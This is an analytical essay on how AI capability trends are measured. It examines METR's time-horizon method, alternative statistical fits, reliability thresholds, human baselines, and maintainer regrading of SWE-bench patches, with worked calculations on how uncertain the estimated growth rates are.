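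The fit doesn't show whether AI models improve at the same rate at winning medals and at making valid entries. It gives each model a single ability and each item a fixed difficulty, so a second ability that grew more slowly would show up only as a poorer fit. Someone could test this with the same data by estimating the models' abilities separately from each of the three results and comparing their growth, though 38 competitions may be too few for a firm answer.

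The conversion also depends on the graders. For GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks, Liu and colleagues had a language model score each output from 1 to 5, without human work for comparison, and counted a 4 or 5 as success. The estimated task lengths were typically 4 to 15 minutes, and a stricter judge would have produced longer estimates for the same tasks. Average discrimination was 1.10 on GDPval and 3.92 on METR's tasks. Noisier grading on GDPval may partly explain the gap. Liu and colleagues also counted a METR task as a success if the model passed at least half of its attempts, which removes some of the randomness and may contribute to the gap.

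They found that the frontier horizon doubled about every six months and described this as independent confirmation of METR's trend. The result is partly independent, because many of the newer models had never attempted METR's tasks, but its time scale came from METR's tasks and human times. The horizon lengths agree less well than the growth rates. Their best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, had a horizon of roughly two hours, whereas the longest METR had measured by January 2026 was about five.

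### Does every doubling represent the same progress?

Liu and colleagues assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, as METR does. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models in METR's newer data. They started with the version of METR's curve in which all models share one length slope. They first replaced its straight line with a flexible curve that never turns downwards, so longer tasks are never easier on average. METR had already tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but these did no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all the models, which is far less prone to fitting noise.

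They then built a full item response model in which every task has its own difficulty. The model is explanatory, meaning that it uses known facts about a task to help predict its difficulty. The flexible curve gives the expected difficulty based on the time humans take. Each family of related tasks can be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and each task can differ from its family. All tasks have the same discrimination, as in Rasch's model. The fit also allows for the tendency of repeated attempts at one task to have the same result.

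Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes was a quirk of the sample by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both new versions predicted the results more accurately than the straight line under all 12 combinations of four accuracy scores and three ways of weighting the tasks.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from six models of roughly GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons were outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the bend comes from the pooled data. The bend has little effect on the newest horizons because the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

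The analysis also gives each model an ability score that isn't converted to human time. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to fit the logarithmic scale of METR's horizons, and the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The scores were closer to METR's horizons than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved model were. They suggest that METR may be unintentionally measuring ability in this sense rather than human time. A straight line is accurate enough over the whole suite to rank and space the models correctly, but it is less accurate for converting each ability to a task length, at least in the flat stretch.

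On METR's chart, two rises of equal height represent nearly equal gains in ability, and each adds about the same amount to the log-odds of success on any given task. But the labels between 2 and 30 minutes are somewhat inaccurate measures of how long tasks take humans. If we correct them, equal multiples of time in that range no longer represent equal gains in ability.

Whether equal gains in log-odds count as equal progress is partly a matter of convention. Samejima noted in 1969 that test results can rank people by ability but can't show that the gap between one pair is larger than the gap between another. The best remedy, in Samejima's view, was to choose a scale on which ability has a linear relationship with an important external variable. METR's choice of human time follows this advice, and the flat stretch is where the relationship isn't linear.

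Nguyen and Fithian varied the statistical model, but every pass and failure came from METR's scorer, so their results don't show how the trend would look under maintainers' standards. Their method would extend easily to a second set of pass/fail judgments. An analyst could estimate a separate curve of difficulty against human time for the strict criterion and see whether it rises more steeply on long tasks than the curve for the lenient criterion.

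### An ability scale without human time

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, measures progress without timing anyone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It treats whole benchmarks as items and uses each model's average score on them:

log-odds of the expected score = slope of the benchmark × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)

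The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but no human times or release dates. No model took every benchmark, but their benchmarks overlapped enough to put them all on one scale. So an old model can be compared with a new one even if the old one fails everything on today's hard tests and the new one gets full marks on the early ones.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Because a unit has no obvious meaning, Ho and colleagues compared capabilities with METR's time horizons for the models that had both. Capability was roughly linear in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85), so a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. They also found that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, similar to the speed-up in METR's data. But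 in simulations with no real acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time.

The agreement makes it less likely that METR's trend is a product of its human completion times or its particular tasks. It provides little evidence about growth under stricter criteria, because the index uses each benchmark's own rule for a correct answer. SWE-bench Verified, for example, counts a software fix as correct if it passes the tests, so the score doesn't reflect whether a maintainer would want the code. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and that some contain many errors, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

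Stricter marking that penalised every model equally would only make the benchmarks look more difficult. The index would grow more slowly only if stricter marking penalised newer models more than older ones. Even then, the effect would be smaller if only a few benchmarks had changed their rules.

Some evidence suggests that a single capability score misses differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data, which Ho and colleagues cite, found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. These differences are between kinds of task, and two criteria applied to the same output would probably agree more closely. But they show that developers can improve one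 skill faster than another, which would have to happen for progress under a strict criterion to fall behind progress under a looser one.

If one index were built from lenient scores and another from strict ones, their growth rates wouldn't be directly comparable, because the data don't determine the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set it by fixing the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1. The two indexes could have different units, and one might appear to grow twice as fast for that reason alone. Putting both on the same scale would require some scores in common or an outside measure, such as human time.

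## Does the trend change when success must be more reliable, or as reliable as a human's?

METR reports horizons at two reliability thresholds, 50% and 80%. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons and followed a similar trend. On its page of current estimates, METR still calls the two trends "very similar". The doubling times that METR (2026) published with its larger suite, such as 131 days since 2023, are for the 50% horizon only.

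Some of this similarity comes from the method. On a logistic curve, the gap between the two horizons depends only on the length slope b:

log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon) = ln 4 / b ≈ 1.39 / b

The 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of 5 when the slope is 0.6 and by a factor of 11 when it is 0.4. An analyst who assumes that all models share one slope can't detect slower growth in the 80% horizon, because a shared slope makes both horizons double at the same rate.

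A shared slope predicts results better than separate ones, but perhaps only because each separate slope is a noisy estimate, as METR (2026) suggests. So the true slopes could still differ.

METR's published horizons give each model its own slope, so the 50% and 80% trends could diverge. But METR doesn't treat the 80% horizon as an independent measurement. Only two numbers describe each curve, so an agent that gets better at long tasks it used to fail may end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon.

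### Has the gap between 50% and 80% widened?

For some recent models the gap is about twice as large as it used to be:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | about 4 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | about 10 |

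GPT-5 had raised the records for both the 50% and 80% horizons. The previous best 80% horizon was 20 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Opus 4.5, which METR measured four months after GPT-5, had a 50% horizon twice as long as GPT-5's but an 80% horizon only two minutes longer. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came out about a year apart, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon doubled 2.2 times.

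That looks like slower growth at the stricter threshold, but the evidence comes mostly from two Claude models. For OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio varied between 4.3 and 6.8 without steadily rising or falling. In the comments on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, one reader used these ratios to argue that the slopes show no consistent trend. The post's author replied that OpenAI's slopes had flattened by a statistically significant amount, but conceded that the trend was noisy.

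The ratio also depends on the task suite and the fitting method. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and found that the 80% horizon was more than a quarter of the 50% horizon for 15 of 32 models on the original suite, but for only one of 20 on the larger suite. For Opus 4.6, METR's shared-slope fit gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, which brings the ratio back to about 5. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made every curve slightly too shallow, which generally made the 80% horizons too short.

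Even a real widening of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would have a modest effect on the 80% trend if it happened over a long period. Suppose the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from 5 to 10 over three years while the 50% horizon doubled every 131 days. The 50% horizon would double about 8.4 times and the 80% horizon about 7.4 times, so the 80% doubling time would be 149 days. If the same widening happened within a single year, the 80% doubling time for that year would be 204 days.

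### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

METR notes that when reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, an agent may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before a task is worth automating. Its task suite can't measure reliability that high. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, but the whole Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228. An agent that fails 1% of the time will pass 100 tasks in a row more than a third of the time, but 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

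The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Most tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on accurately.

Extending the existing curves to 99% success, with the slopes METR originally estimated, gives horizons of about 34 seconds for GPT-5 (slope 0.58) and 6 seconds for Opus 4.5 (slope 0.40). Opus 4.5, the newer model, has less than a fifth of GPT-5's 99% horizon even though its 50% horizon is twice as long. Neither figure is a usable measurement, but comparing them shows how much a 99% horizon depends on the slope.

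METR expects the true trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that depends on the slopes staying much the same. The 99% horizon is 4.6/b doublings below the 50% horizon, more than three times as far below as the 80% horizon, so it is more than three times as sensitive to any drift in the slope b. The three-year widening described above, which lengthened the 80% doubling time from 131 to 149 days, would lengthen the 99% doubling time to about 217 days.

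### Does an agent's risk of failure change during a task?

A theory of how agents fail might give better estimates where data are scarce. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for each minute the task would take a person. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In Forethought's web edition of the paper, Ord reasons that a task may consist of many steps, and that failing at any of them can end the attempt.

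Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers and engineers use when a hazard changes over time:

chance of success = 2^−(task length / 50% horizon)^k

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has survived, the more likely it is to survive the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant hazard was probably wrong.

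The three curves disagree most about high reliability. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50%, they predict:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Logistic, b = 0.6 | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |

The data don't favour either the logistic or the Weibull curve, since each fitted better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curves put the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. Hamilton reckons that telling the two apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

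The choice of curve matters less for the growth rate. Under each curve, the 99% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as the curve's shape stays the same, so both grow at the same rate. Hamilton found no clear relationship between k and how capable a model was; better models had a lower hazard throughout. But a small change in k would be easy to miss. If k fell from 0.6 to 0.55, the 80% horizon would shrink by 16% relative to the 50% horizon, which is well within the measurement error, but the 99% horizon would shrink by nearly half.

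*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives a logistic curve by treating each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, like a chess game between two rated players. This doesn't require a hazard model, in which failures build up step by step. In the simplest version, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a one-hour task with probability 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. The 99% horizon is then 1/99 of the 50% horizon. This version is METR's curve with a b of 0.69.

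### What a single success curve can't reveal

Zhao proves that METR's success curves can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. Each task has only one length, so comparing short and long tasks also means comparing different tasks.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Overall, the agent succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate falls by 27% over the first hour but by only about 5% an hour between 4 and 16 hours, as if the hazard were declining. In Zhao's model, a Weibull fit with a k of 0.6 shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. The k within a task could even be above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises during the task.

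In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome, which suggests that failure depends more on the task than on luck during a run. Zhao cites an estimate that the horizon at which four attempts all succeed half the time is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If every task of a given length were equally hard, succeeding four times in a row half the time would require an 84% success rate on each attempt, and the horizon would be about seven times shorter with a b of 0.6.

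Zhao's estimates of k from the repeated runs gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For nine of the ten frontier models on METR's larger suite, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. When the analysis included only tasks with measured human times, they did not point to a rising hazard for any of the ten. The evidence for a rising hazard also depends on the assumption that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own.

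Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next step. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The assumption therefore can't be taken for granted, though agent tasks may behave differently.

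The best way to get 99% reliability depends on which explanation is right. If longer tasks cause more errors at every step, it helps to divide the work and check each part. In Zhao's experiment, giving Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and setting the remaining steps as a new task brought errors back to about the short-task level. If failures depend mainly on the task, it helps more to learn which tasks not to delegate. Neither explanation implies that the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, unless newer models differ from older ones in how their risk changes during a task or in how unevenly they perform across tasks.

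Differences between tasks may also affect the level of the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Moss treats this as a change in level that shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, which is consistent with a factor of ten being 3.3 doublings. METR's alternative curves often raised the 80% horizon instead, by as much as 100% for recent models. The two corrections differ by a factor of up to 20, so the growth rate of the 80% horizon is more certain than its length.

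### As reliable as a human

Because people also fail long tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed reliability threshold with a comparison to METR's baseliners, the people METR paid to attempt its tasks. A model's human-relative horizon is the length of the longest tasks it completes at least as reliably as they do. Reliability here means how often an attempt passes the scoring function, regardless of the quality of the passing work.

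The horizon is the point where two logistic curves cross. Let A be the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task and b its length slope, and let Aₕ and bₕ be the same quantities for people. Setting the two log-odds equal gives:

A − b × log₂(minutes) = Aₕ − bₕ × log₂(minutes)

log₂(human-relative horizon in minutes) = (A − Aₕ) / (b − bₕ)

GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. It had an A of 4.1 and a b of 0.58, against 2.55 and 0.39 for the baseliners. Dividing the difference in A (1.55) by the difference in slope (0.19) puts the crossing at about 8.2 doublings of one minute, or 269 minutes with the unrounded values.

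At that length, both succeeded about 35% of the time. The baseliners' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, so matching them requires more than 50% success on shorter tasks and less than 50% on longer ones.

This explains most of the difference in growth. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The same yearly increase d in the model's log-odds adds d/b doublings to the 50% horizon and d/(b − bₕ) to the human-relative horizon. With GPT-5's slope, the second number is about three times the first, close to the observed ratio of 3.6.

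The formula also becomes unstable as the model's slope approaches the human slope. If the model is better than people on short tasks, the crossing point then moves towards infinity. For GPT-5, reducing b from 0.58 to 0.48 would make the 50% horizon about 2.8 times as long and the human-relative horizon more than 500 times as long.

Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope was 0.40 and the baseliners' was 0.38, which gave a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had measured a month earlier, had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. The post warns against taking the Opus 4.5 figure literally. The fitted curves put Opus 4.5 ahead of the baseliners at every task length in METR's suite, but they predict almost no success for either on tasks lasting years.

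Better-paid or more motivated people might have done much better than the baseliners, whose success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22% according to the fitted curve. If that rate were 50%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These hypothetical people would succeed about 77% of the time on 36-minute tasks, so matching them would be almost the same criterion as METR's 80% threshold, at which Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes.

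Comparing AI with people who also fail is sensible, since nobody requires a human to complete every month-long project. But a measure can't support a forecast if it ranges from half an hour to 800,000 years depending on how hard a few contractors tried. The 1.9-month doubling time has the same weakness, because it depends on the small difference between the two slopes.

### Human times under a stricter criterion

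Human failures also affect ordinary time horizons, because METR calculates a task's length only from successful human attempts. Someone who gives up after three hours would presumably have needed longer than that to finish. In a reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raised AI time horizons by 28–47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant.

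An increase of that size is about half a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at recent rates. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14% but barely changed the doubling times. This does not account for the untested possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

ErnestScribbler kept the same success criterion throughout, but a stricter one would also increase the time people take to complete the tasks. If every task took people twice as long, all the horizons would double and the growth rate would stay the same, but it would change if the increase were proportionally larger for some tasks than for others.

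Suppose the extra work takes half an hour on every task. A half-hour task becomes a one-hour task, but an eight-hour task becomes 8.5 hours. Going from the shorter task to the longer one would then take 3.1 doublings instead of four, so a doubling time of four months would become 5.2 months over that range. The effect fades once horizons reach several days, because half an hour is a small fraction of such long tasks.

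Extra work could also increase faster than task length. If it makes a half-hour task 25% longer but doubles the length of an eight-hour one, the same rise becomes 4.7 doublings and the doubling time falls to 3.4 months. This would partly offset any tendency for AI agents to fall further short of the strict criterion on long tasks, because those tasks would also take humans longer.

The new human times would be hard to measure because fewer people would meet the strict criterion, and those who did might be the most skilled and the fastest. If so, their times would understate how long the tasks take a typical professional, probably most on long tasks. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too short, and growth in horizons would look too slow. A study that regrades AI outputs should therefore also regrade the human attempts and count how many people no longer pass.

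## Does coding progress look slower when maintainers judge it instead of tests?

METR has run two studies that regrade AI-written code by maintainers' standards, and the larger one also regraded human code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests written for the human solutions 38% of the time (±19 points), roughly what its one-hour time horizon would predict.

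METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. Only four had passed the tests, and those still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs each, about a third of the time a human spent on the whole job.

Zero out of four is weak evidence about how often test-passing code is good enough to merge. Even if half of such code were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The comparison also covers only one model, so it can't show a trend.

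### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR published a much larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, on 10 March 2026. It uses SWE-bench Verified, the test-graded benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 software projects. METR recruited four active maintainers, who together covered 95 issues. Two maintain the machine learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest.

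Maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models released between June 2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. This matters because reviewers seem to hold AI code to a higher standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed all automated checks. They were less willing to accept AI-generated changes for all eight types of change. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. METR's blinding was imperfect, since maintainers could have recognised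 old human patches from their own projects or guessed from a patch's style that an AI had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejections must have been close calls, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore reports AI merge rates relative to the human rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 50%.

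Maintainers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran 30 AI-written performance fixes that projects had merged, and found that only 18 delivered the intended improvement. A merge decision is stricter than a set of tests, but it is still one person's judgement after reading the code.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so the maintainers' pass rate couldn't exceed the tests'. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one issue, and correcting for errors at that rate barely changed the results.

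Some conditions favoured the AI models. For example, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any. Other conditions worked against the models. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code.

### A clear difference in level and an unclear one in growth

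The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). It also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly from model to model (standard error 5.5), so the 95% interval for the difference in growth runs from about −1 to 20 points a year.

The growth result depends heavily on the choice of data. Standard errors are in brackets, and a positive number in the last column means the merge rate rose more slowly.

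| Analysis | Merge rate below test pass rate, points | Difference in growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, adjusted for human patches | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

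The merge rate is well below the test pass rate in every row, but the difference in growth between the two rates ranges from 24 points a year in one direction to 12 in the other. The scikit-learn result differs from each of the other two projects' results by about 2.5 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from the projects or from the individual maintainers.

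Adjusting for human patches divides every merge rate by 0.68, which raises both the rate and its annual growth. From the adjusted and unadjusted results, we can infer that the test pass rate averaged about 58% and rose by 28 percentage points a year, while the unadjusted merge rate averaged about 23% and rose by 12.5 points a year.

METR's standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the difference in growth would vary from about 5 to 13 points a year and the difference in level from about 16 to 30 points.

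These averages also show that maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests. If they had accepted the same 39% from every model, the unadjusted merge rate would have risen by 11 points a year, slightly less than it did. The gap would have widened by 17 points a year, more than the 15.5 that METR observed. The widening therefore doesn't show that newer models' passing code is less acceptable to maintainers.

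The state-of-the-art row excludes GPT-5, whose code quality METR found substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Without GPT-5, the difference in growth falls by more than half, and its 95% interval runs from about −20 to 28 points a year. Some of the apparent slowdown is therefore a difference between two companies' models. But GPT-5 set a record on METR's own time horizon measure when it was released, so it isn't obvious that a study about forecasting should exclude it.

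### Did the merge rate rise at all?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from METR's merge rates that AI models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post compares three descriptions of the data: a gentle upward slope, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. To test them, the author left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and predicted the missing merge rate. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the slope, 0.0117 for the step, and 0.0100 for the constant. The slope's predictions were therefore typically off by about 11 percentage points, and the constant's by about 10.

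With so few models, a slope can't easily outperform a constant in this test. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of each other in 2025, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out eight months before them. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the slope must be extrapolated backwards over a longer period than the one it was fitted to. For these release dates and equal random errors, a slope predicts better than a constant on average only if the true slope is at least 1.9 times its standard error. The constant could therefore often predict better even if merge rates were rising steadily.

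The same statistical procedure does detect growth in the test pass rate. The models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, and for these figures the procedure gives a much lower error for a slope (about 0.003) than for a constant (0.026). So growth in the merge rate is harder to detect than growth in the test pass rate. That is expected when maintainers accept well under half of the passing patches, because any growth is then smaller in percentage points while the random errors are about as large.

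Programming ability can improve while the merge rate stays flat, because a patch rejected only for code quality counts as a failure, just like one that fails the tests. METR found that the merge rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now had only code quality problems.

Some readers of the post pointed out that GPT-5 is the only OpenAI model in the data, so its low merge rate is weak evidence about progress over time, and that the Claude models alone show improvement. Others wanted the comparison to use each company's largest model throughout, because three of the four Claude models come from the mid-sized Sonnet line. These are reasonable objections to the claim that progress had stopped, but they also apply to any precise estimate of its speed.

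### Growth in time horizons

METR also converted the results into time horizons. The last column is the horizon according to the tests divided by the horizon according to maintainers.

| Model | Released | Horizon, tests | Horizon, maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
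| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR says the test-based horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is overstated roughly sevenfold. It considers this difference in level the most robust finding from the horizon analysis.

The size of the difference is less certain than its existence. SWE-bench gives human times only as broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR used the geometric mean of each range. The tasks therefore have only a handful of distinct lengths, and a horizon of a few minutes is at or below the shortest. Because maintainers accepted only 39% of passing patches, there might be no true 50% horizon, although a logistic curve always produces one.

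METR also appears to have fitted these curves to the raw merge decisions, without adjusting for the fact that maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches. If the horizon were set at half the human rate, it would be the task length at which 34% of patches are merged, instead of 50%. With a length slope of 0.6, this would increase Claude Sonnet 4.5's maintainer horizon from 8 minutes to about 17. The test-based horizon would then be about three times as long as the maintainer horizon, rather than six or seven times.

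METR estimates that the test-based horizon's doubling time was 9.8 months shorter than the maintainer horizon's. The 95% interval for the difference (tests minus maintainers) runs from −157.9 to 2.1 months, which METR calls too wide to take seriously. The interval is so lopsided because doubling time approaches infinity as growth approaches zero, so if the maintainer horizon barely grew, its doubling time could be ten years or a hundred.

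The horizons and release dates in the table are enough to reproduce the estimate and see what drives it. The calculation below, which is not METR's, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons, first for all five models and then with one left out.

| Models included | Doubling time, tests | Doubling time, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 months | 14 months |
| Without GPT-5 | 4 months | 8 months |
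| Without Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 months | 37 months |
| Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 months | none (a slight decline) |

The doubling time based on maintainers' judgments is 14 months, but leaving out a single model can change it to 8 or 37 months, or leave no growth, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "2 minutes" is rounded, so the actual value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Across that range, the doubling time varies from 10 to 20 months.

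Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the test-based doubling time from 4 months to 11, though the estimate is otherwise stable. Under either criterion, most of the evidence about growth comes from comparing that 2024 model with four from 2025.

Doublings per year are easier to compare than doubling times, which become infinite when growth stops. In this calculation, the test-based horizon grew by 2.8 doublings a year and the maintainer horizon by 0.9. The difference is 1.9, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.5. That interval is wide enough to include both equal growth in the two horizons and no growth in the maintainer horizon.

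### How many models would settle it?

The precision of such a comparison depends on how many models it includes, how far apart their release dates are, and how much the ratio of the two horizons varies around its trend. For models spread evenly over time, the standard error of the difference in growth is approximately:

standard error = 3.5 × scatter / (years × √number of models)

Doubling the period covered helps as much as quadrupling the number of models. In METR's data the scatter is about 0.8 doublings, so a typical model's ratio is off the trend by a factor of 1.7. The next table, also a new calculation, shows how many models a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in growth at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the scatter stays the same.

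| True doubling times, tests and maintainers | Models over 15 months | Models over 2 years | Models over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 months | 10 | 6 | about 5 |
| 4 and 6 months | 38 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 and 5 months | about 100 | 42 | 19 |

METR's five models over 15 months are too few to reliably detect even a threefold difference in doubling time. A smaller difference, with the strict horizon doubling every six months instead of every four, would still matter a lot to forecasters because it would fall behind by one doubling every year. Detecting that difference over the same period would take 38 models.

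These figures are rough because five models are too few to estimate scatter reliably. Without GPT-5, the scatter falls to about 0.5, and most of the figures would roughly halve. Reviewing more issues per model would also reduce the scatter, as would including tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to several days.

The years in the table are the years between the models' release dates, so a study wouldn't have to last that long. METR used stored runs from Epoch AI, and maintainers could review patches from old and new models in the same month. A study of models released from mid-2024 to late 2026 would need about 11 models to have a good chance of distinguishing a four-month doubling time from a six-month one. It is harder to find tasks that the old models sometimes pass and the new ones sometimes fail.

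Testing longer tasks might change the answer as well as make it more precise. The human patches in the March study changed about 17 lines of code on average, and those in the 2025 comparison changed more than 500. Maintainers accepted 39% of the test-passing patches on the small tasks, while METR's staff accepted none of the four on the large ones. We'd expect this if maintainers find more to object to in longer work, which would slow the growth of the strict horizon. But the 2025 reviewers also required tests and documentation, and much of the agent's code they judged was written for a project with unusually high standards.

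### Models released since September 2025

Both of METR's comparisons end before the releases that many programmers regard as a turning point. *November Inflection* (2026) says that AI coding tools became able to solve much harder problems in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges such claims but notes that people had also claimed rapid progress throughout 2025, when the merge rates showed little.

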